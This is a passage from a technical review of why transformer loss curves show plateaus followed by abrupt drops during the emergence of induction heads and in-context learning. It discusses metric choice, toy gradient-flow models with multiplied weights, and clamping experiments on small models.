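Raising the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.75 moves the measured emergence point later by a third, and the highest cutoff puts it about 65% later than the fitted lines do. Across three random seeds, Aoyama and colleagues found a standard deviation of only about 2–16% in the emergence point, depending on the settings, so the choice of rule can shift the emergence point more than the random seed does.

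Changing the cutoff would shift the emergence step by different amounts in different runs. Suppose two models' scores both start rising from zero at step 1,000, one by 0.1 every 100 steps and the other by 0.02. With a cutoff of 0.2, the first model's induction heads emerge at step 1,200 and the second's at step 2,000. With a cutoff of 0.5, they emerge at steps 1,500 and 3,500. The fitted lines would give step 1,000 for both.

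Aoyama and colleagues found that repeating word pairs in more of the training text made the score rise more steeply but had no significant effect on the emergence point. Using a cutoff score would probably have made repetition appear to bring emergence forward, because a steeper curve reaches any given score sooner. A cutoff could also miss induction heads in models trained with large batches, whose scores were lower at the end of training. The fitted lines separate the start of the rise from its slope, but they assume that the curve has three roughly straight parts.

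Changing the metric can shift the emergence point further. Aoyama and colleagues' fitted formulas for 1,024-token contexts put the start of the rise in accuracy at about step 9,200 with batches of 16, roughly three times as late as the rise in the prefix-matching score. With batches of 512, accuracy starts to rise at about step 1,180, less than one and a half times as late, so no fixed correction converts one metric's emergence point into the other's.

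### A robustness check from grammar learning

Chen and colleagues tested whether a sudden change still looks sudden with a different metric and a different time axis. They studied grammar in BERT, which is a different kind of model from those discussed so far, but their method would also work for in-context learning.

One study tracked two accuracies over the first 300,000 steps of training, in three runs with different seeds. The first is based on attention. For each type of grammatical relation, such as an adjective and its noun, the study used the attention head that best picks out related words and counted how often that head's strongest link was correct. The second accuracy comes from BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The model is correct if it gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, such as "These patients do respect themselves" rather than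 "These patients do respect himself". Both accuracies rose abruptly, the attention measure first, during a steep drop in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

Because both accuracies are thresholded metrics, the researchers replaced them with continuous versions. For attention, they used the amount of attention on the right word. For the sentence pairs, they used

p / (p + q)

where p is the probability of the correct sentence and q that of the incorrect one. Both breaks remained clear.

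The result for sentence pairs is stronger than the attention result, because the attention measure still passes through a softmax, which can create a plateau followed by a sharp rise. The sentence measure is also an S-shaped function of the difference between the two log-probabilities, but a model that can't tell the sentences apart starts at 50%, where the curve is steepest. Any steady improvement would show up immediately, so the formula can't explain a flat start.

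They then considered whether the time axis was responsible. If something made the optimiser take longer steps, the model would change more per step, and a gradual development would look compressed. The scheduled increase in the learning rate ended at step 10,000, well before the breaks, but other factors can affect step length. The researchers therefore replotted the curves against three measures of how far the weights had moved:

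- the overall size of the weights, or weight norm
- their distance from their starting values
- the total length of the path they had followed, estimated by adding up the distances between checkpoints

The breaks appeared on all three axes. The weight norm is a fairly demanding test for the grammar break because the norm starts to grow faster there, which stretches the axis and should make the break look gentler.

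Chen and colleagues also changed the training to discourage attention between grammatically related words. With this change, neither break appeared clearly, which is good evidence that the breaks depend on what the model learns and not only on how they are plotted. But they accept that such breaks might disappear with a different architecture or different optimiser settings.

The weight-based time axes would be especially useful for the small models in the 2022 study of induction heads. Their learning rate was still increasing when the in-context learning score began to rise, so larger weight updates could have compressed part of the transition into fewer training steps. Replotting those curves would require only the saved weights.

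## Small models in which the loss itself drops suddenly

In some small transformers trained on a single artificial task, the loss barely changes for much of training and then falls almost to its minimum within a short stretch. Loss has no threshold that could make gradual progress look sudden, and with only one task, averaging over different skills can't hide or create a jump. A calculation with two or three weights can produce a loss curve of the same shape.

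### Weights that multiply each other

The calculation uses gradient flow, training in the limit of infinitely small steps. Each weight changes continuously, at a rate equal to the downward slope of the loss along that weight. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

Suppose first that a model has one weight, w, and a loss of (1 − w)²/2. Then

dw/dt = 1 − w

The weight moves fastest at the start and slows down as it approaches 1, so the loss has no plateau. Now suppose the output is a product of two weights, u = a × b, and the loss is (1 − u)²/2. The slopes are

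da/dt = b × (1 − u) and db/dt = a × (1 − u)

Each weight's speed is now proportional to the other weight. If both are tiny, neither can move much, even though the error is as large as it can be. If they start out equal they stay equal, so u = a², and

du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

The solution is an S-shaped curve, and the log-odds of u rise by two per unit of time. If both weights start at 0.001, u starts at 10⁻⁶, reaches 50% at time 6.9, and takes only 2.2 units of time to go from 10% to 90%.

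With three equal weights, u = w³. Each weight's speed is proportional to the product of the other two, so dw/dt = w²(1 − u), which gives

du/dt = 3u^(4/3) × (1 − u)

Starting from the same value of 10⁻⁶, where each weight is 0.01, u takes about 98 units to reach 10% and about 2 more to reach 90%.

| Metric | 10% of change | Half | 90% of change | Width | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
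| Two weights, product u | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 0.32 |
| Two weights, loss | 5.4 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| Three weights, product u | 98.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Three weights, loss | 97.4 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 2.1 | 0.02 |

The width of the drop is nearly the same in all four rows. Adding the third weight makes the wait before the drop about 14 times as long but does not make the drop faster, so the three-weight curve looks more abrupt only because the wait is longer.

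The starting values matter for the same reason. If every weight starts ten times smaller, the two-weight product reaches one half 2.3 units later, while the three-weight product takes about 1,000 units to get there instead of 99. The width stays at about 2 in both cases.

### A steady quantity behind each drop

While u is small, 1 − u is close to 1, and the equations become simple. In the two-weight case,

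d(ln u)/dt = 2(1 − u) ≈ 2

so the logarithm of u rises at a constant rate throughout the plateau. By time 5 it has gone from −13.8 to −3.8, but the loss has fallen by only about 4%. In the three-weight case, the steady quantity is the inverse of a single weight:

d(1/w)/dt = −(1 − u) ≈ −1

It starts at 100 and falls by one per unit of time until it is close to 1. At time 50, it has fallen by half, while the loss has fallen by less than 0.002%.

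The drop in the loss is therefore real, even though another metric shows steady progress. Which metric shows it depends on how many weights are multiplied together. In the three-weight run, ln u makes only 15% of its total rise in the first 50 units, so the log scale that straightens the two-weight curve does not straighten this one.

The steady quantity could in principle be calculated from the loss, because u = 1 − √(2 × loss), but measurement error makes this impossible while u is very small. If the smallest change researchers can detect in the loss is 0.1%, they can't distinguish u from zero until it reaches about 0.0005. In the three-weight run, that happens at about time 87, when most of the wait before the drop is over. Researchers could see progress much sooner by measuring the weights directly, if they knew which ones to look at.

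### The same equations in attention models

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) analysed this effect in deep linear networks, which multiply an input by several layers of weights with no other operation in between. Their error goes through long plateaus followed by rapid drops, and the dynamics change with depth. Attention also multiplies weights, because a head's output depends on its query, key and value weights together.

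In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) analyzed a model that learns regression from its prompt. Each prompt lists pairs of an input x and a number y, where y is a weighted sum of the components of x. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the pairs before it can predict y for a new x. The model uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, so the softmax's sharpening of attention scores cannot cause any sudden drop in the loss.

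They compared two designs. The first, which is common in theoretical work, replaces the separate key and query matrices with a single matrix, so two sets of weights multiply. The loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped once. When inputs vary equally in all directions, the solution is an S-shaped curve over training, and the length of the plateau grows with the logarithm of one over the initial weight size, as in the two-weight case.

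The second design keeps keys and queries separate, as real transformers do, so three sets of weights multiply. Here the loss fell in several abrupt drops with plateaus between them. In each drop, one head learned one direction in which the inputs vary. For a direction with variance λ and a long prompt, the head's value weight v follows

dv/dt ∝ λ²v² − λ³v⁵

With λ = 1, this becomes v²(1 − v³), the same as the three-weight equation. In an experiment with four directions, whose variances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss fell in four steps, one for each direction, starting with the largest variance. The time a head takes to learn a direction scales with 1/λ², so the last direction takes 16 times as long as the first.

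Zhang and colleagues also plotted the value weight of each head. These weights stayed near zero and then grew abruptly, one after another, as the loss dropped. Measuring a quantity inside the network therefore doesn't guarantee a smoother curve. The inverse of the same weight would have changed much more evenly.

The number of visible drops also depends on the architecture. With eight directions and the simplest heads, the loss had eight plateaus. When each head had four pairs of key and query weights sharing one value weight, only two clear plateaus remained, because once a value weight has grown, it speeds up the training of every pair that shares it. The basic contrast between one drop and several remained when the softmax was added back.

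### Three numbers that form an induction head

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar analysis to an induction head. Each prompt contains N item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the model has to give that item's label. The model has two attention layers, this time with the softmax, and a final output layer.

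They prove that if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training never uses most of the freedom the model has. However large the model is, 19 numbers describe all its weights at every point of training. Only three of them are large at the end, and together they make an induction head:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the repeated item attend to the label whose preceding item matches.
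- γ copies the label that this attention retrieves into the output.

The researchers plotted all 19 numbers next to the loss, and the loss dropped as these three grew. They then trained a model in which only these three could change. The curves were very similar to the original ones, and the induction head formed slightly sooner, so it did not need the other 16 numbers to change first.

Muşat and colleagues prove that in the three-number model, γ passes one half first, then β, then α. An untrained attention layer returns the average of everything in the prompt, which contains a little of the right label, so the output layer gets a training signal from the start. That signal is proportional to 1/N. Once γ has grown, β can start to grow, but its signal passes through two untrained attention layers and is proportional to 1/N². Once β has grown, α gets a strong signal and grows quickly. For long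 prompts, doubling N therefore doubles the time γ needs to grow and quadruples the time until the whole induction head forms.

This plateau has a different cause from the one in the two- and three-weight examples, where a product of weights that all started at exactly zero would never change. Here the weights do start at zero, and the loss plateaus because long prompts dilute the signals. This also means that γ passes one half long before the induction head is complete, so a plot of γ shows part of the circuit in place while the model still can't solve the task.

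### What the model has learned on the plateau

A flat stretch in the loss often corresponds to a partial solution. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled images, then a third image to label, from the same class as one of the first two. There were five possible labels. The loss settled at about 0.69 nats (ln 2), with 50% accuracy, because the model had learned to divide its probability between the two labels in the prompt. The loss then dropped to nearly zero, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

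*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) found a similar partial solution in a task with 32 labels, eight of them in each prompt. Accuracy on new classes first rose slowly as the model learned to guess among the eight labels in the prompt, then jumped to nearly 100%.

The metric affects how much of the learning seems to come before the jump. Guessing among all 32 labels gives 3% accuracy and a loss of ln 32, or 3.47 nats. Guessing among the right eight gives 12.5% accuracy and a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. This partial solution accounts for 40% of the possible fall in loss but only 10% of the possible rise in accuracy. In Singh and colleagues' task, the figures are 57% and 38%.

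Reddy tracked four other measures, all continuous, in six runs aligned at the point where accuracy passed 50%. The probability of naming any label from the prompt rose during the slow phase, as did the final item's attention to labels in general. The other two measures describe the induction circuit itself. They are each label's attention to the item before it and the final item's attention to the correct label. Neither showed any sign of progress until accuracy jumped, when both rose abruptly.

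To explain the jump, Reddy reduced the network to three nested steps. With N pairs in the prompt, and a and b for the strengths of the first and second attention layers,

attention to the preceding item = e^a / (e^a + N)

y = b × attention to the preceding item

attention to the correct label = e^y / (e^y + 2N)

The third step is a classifier that turns the attended label into a prediction. With eight pairs and both strengths at zero, the correct label gets 6% of the attention. Raising a alone to 5 leaves this at 6%, raising b alone to 5 brings it to only 10%, and raising both to 5 brings it to 88%. As with multiplied weights, strengthening one layer helps little until the other has developed, and the nested softmaxes sharpen the effect further. In simulations of this reduced model, the classifier strength first grew slowly and then, according to Reddy, caused the loss to fall off a "cliff".

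In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Every sequence had its own randomly chosen probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the context. The best method is to count how often each token has followed the current one and add one to each count. With three possible tokens, if the current one has occurred ten times before and "2" followed it six times, the estimate for "2" is (6 + 1) / (10 + 3), or 54%. A partial solution uses simpler statistics, counting how often each token occurs and ignoring the order.

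Edelman and colleagues plotted the distance between the model's predictions and those of three strategies: equal probabilities, the crude count and the best method. The model's predictions were closest to each strategy's in turn, and the loss dropped quickly between these stages. Researchers can see from this plot what the model is doing on each plateau, which they can't see from the loss alone, but they need to know the candidate strategies beforehand.

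The stages can differ in their attention patterns as well as in accuracy. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a two-layer model that first ignores the context, then uses only the labels in it and reaches about 75% accuracy, and finally uses whole pairs and reaches 100%. The model uses a different circuit in each phase. A jump on a graph of in-context learning may therefore be one of several, and which one researchers notice depends on its size in the metric they chose.

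### Do partial solutions help or delay the jump?

Reddy removed the slow phase by putting every possible label in each prompt exactly once, so that guessing among the visible labels no longer helped. Only two of six runs then learned the in-context solution, and the other four reached a worse one. In the reduced model, the initial slope that makes the classifier grow is proportional to the number of labels missing from the prompt, so it is zero when none are missing. Without that slope, training starts at a saddle point, a flat spot from which the weights can move towards either outcome.

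When Edelman and colleagues changed the training sequences so that the crude count was useless, the model learned the best method sooner. This held even when they tested it on the original kind of sequence. They conclude that learning the crude count probably delayed learning the best method.

Both results can hold because the tasks differ. In Reddy's task, learning to name visible labels trains a classifier that the final solution also needs. In the Markov-chain task, the crude count lowers the loss without requiring the model to look back one token, which the first layer must learn to do. In both cases, the flat loss curve doesn't show whether what the model learns during the plateau helps produce the sudden drop or delays it.

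### Shortening the wait by fixing part of the circuit

If components that depend on one another cause the plateau, starting training with some of them already in place should shorten it. In the three-weight example, when all three weights start at 0.01, the product reaches one half at time 99. If one weight is fixed at 1, the product reaches one half at time 4.6. If two are fixed, it does so at time 0.7, with no plateau.

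Singh and colleagues ran this experiment on an induction circuit. They held chosen parts of the network's internal activity at ideal values throughout training, a method they call clamping, and let the rest learn. For simplicity, they kept only one head active in the second layer. The results were:

| Part supplied in finished form | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
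| Attention to the previous token | Similar plateau and drop |
| The whole previous-token head | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and copying | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| Everything except copying | Smooth exponential fall |

They conclude that three parts interact to produce the jump: the previous-token head, the matching of the current item with earlier ones, and the copying of the label. The model learned each part smoothly, or nearly so, once the other two were in place. Earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two and treated copying as easy.

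This is stronger evidence than a plot of attention over time, because the researchers changed the cause and saw the shape of the loss change. The choice of metric can't explain that change, since they plotted the same loss in every case. The simple product of weights doesn't fully match this result, because fixing a weight there shortens the wait but leaves the drop about as wide as before, while in the real network the drop itself became faster.

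The three parts also respond to different features of the data. Adding classes of characters slowed matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the jump in the full model, so the loss curve alone would not have shown which part was responsible.

The researchers also measured the strength of each second-layer head, defined as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. The heads grew stronger as the loss dropped, and one became clearly stronger than the rest. That head alone could reach 98% accuracy, and so could the other heads together. When the researchers trained the network with only one of these heads active, it still learned the task, but later. The timing of the drop therefore depends partly on how many heads are learning the same thing simultaneously.

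### Attention that improves while the loss is flat

Reddy's measures of the induction circuit stayed low until the jump. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found a case where the relevant attention improves well before the jump.

The main task is a moving-window sum. The model takes 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and outputs 16 more. The first output repeats the first input, and each later output is the sum, modulo 17, of the input at the same position and the one before it. If the input begins 5, 9, 14, the output begins 5, 14, 6, because 9 + 14 is 23, which is 6 modulo 17. The model is a transformer with one layer and one linear-attention head. Every training step uses 256 new sequences, so the model cannot improve by memorising a fixed training set.

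The loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly, and accuracy rose just as suddenly at the same time. For this task, replacing a thresholded metric with a continuous one makes little difference to how sudden the learning looks.

Gopalani and Hu also measured how much of the attention fell on the numbers needed for each answer:

attention progress = total attention on the right positions / total attention on all positions

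Linear attention can be negative, so the attention progress measure uses absolute values. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely decreased while attention progress grew notably, which rescaling a flat loss could not have shown.

Part of the early rise may occur because the measure is a ratio, which ignores the overall strength of attention. If attention on the right positions grew from 0.001 to 0.01 while the rest stayed at 0.01, progress would rise from 9% to 50%, although total attention would still be very small. The measure also requires knowing which positions are right, which is easy when the task is a sum but hard for most uses of language.

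Two other measurements changed during the plateau. Early in training, the model tended to repeat the same number. The share of answers identical to the next one rose to about 0.8 within 50 steps, then fell as attention improved. The internal vectors at different answer positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, before separating again. During the plateau, the model had already learned the first answer, which only requires copying.

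To test whether attention causes the plateau, the researchers multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 from the start made the model learn faster, and similar boosts that began at step 25, 50 or 75 also helped. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made the plateau much longer. The factor of 10 also changed the similarity of the internal vectors, which peaked only briefly, at about 0.6.

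In a second test, they fixed some of the weights from a finished model and retrained the rest from scratch. When they fixed the embeddings and the weights that determine attention, the new model learned much faster and had no significant plateau. The plateau remained when they fixed the MLP, or only the embeddings and output layer. So the slow part is learning where to attend, rather than what to do with the numbers the model finds there.

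The plateau also occurred with softmax attention, with more layers and heads, with a different optimiser, and on tasks such as multi-digit addition and reordering a sequence. On one task, where every answer was a copy of the first number, the loss had no noticeable plateau, but accuracy still had a short one. A plateau in accuracy alone can therefore come from the threshold, even in a kind of model whose loss does plateau on harder tasks.

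Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn. Their interventions locate the bottleneck but don't establish that multiplied weights cause it.

### How language models differ

Each model described so far learns one task, and its loss measures little else. Ordinary text mixes many tasks, and if a model learns them at different times, their separate drops can average into a smooth curve. The two- and three-weight examples suggest that some drops would spread out much more than others. Products of three weights that start between 0.01 and 0.02 reach one half anywhere between time 49 and time 99, although each drop takes only 2 units. Products of two weights that start between 0.001 and 0.002 all reach one half between time 6.2 and time 6.9, so their average loss would still fall abruptly.

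In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) studied a step towards such a mixture. In their task, the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, which can differ in importance. When the groups differed clearly, the loss fell in three stages. All attention heads first learned the most important group, and then individual heads moved on to the others. When the differences were smaller, the stages overlapped. When the groups were equally important, the model learned one group first and then the other two together. The data, as well as the model, therefore affects whether separate stages remain visible.

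The theory also depends on very small starting weights. Zhang and colleagues found that larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, and that with the largest they tried, the loss fell smoothly from the start. They note that real models often start somewhere in between, and that the resulting loss curves, which mix the two shapes, resemble the formation of induction heads in language models. The rough relative width of 0.67 given earlier for that event is consistent with this, because a product of two weights would have that width if both started at about 0.04. The rise therefore does not require weights close to zero.

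Gradient flow also differs from how developers train language models. Many use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its slope, so a tiny slope does not necessarily produce a tiny step. In the extreme case, every weight would move at constant speed, and the three-weight product would have a relative width of 0.64 instead of 0.02. Gopalani and Hu still saw a plateau with Adam, so the optimiser does not always remove it. But training with Adam may not produce the very long waits that the idealised equations predict.

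Simplifying attention and prompts can reverse the direction of an effect. In the model that Muşat and colleagues analysed, longer prompts delay the formation of the induction head. In the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to language models, longer contexts make the onset earlier, counted in training steps. This is probably because each extra pair in the artificial task adds a wrong answer to rule out, while longer text also contains more repetitions to learn from. Reddy also cautions that larger models may use different mechanisms, and that common training techniques could make the slow phase in his model unnecessary.

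Gopalani and Hu tested early checkpoints of four Pythia language models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 100 science questions. The similarity between internal vectors rose from 0.4–0.65 at the start to above 0.9 within a few steps, and many answers were one repeated token. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These models therefore go through the same degenerate phase as the small ones. The tests did not measure whether attention to the right positions was improving in the meantime, which matters most for in-context learning.
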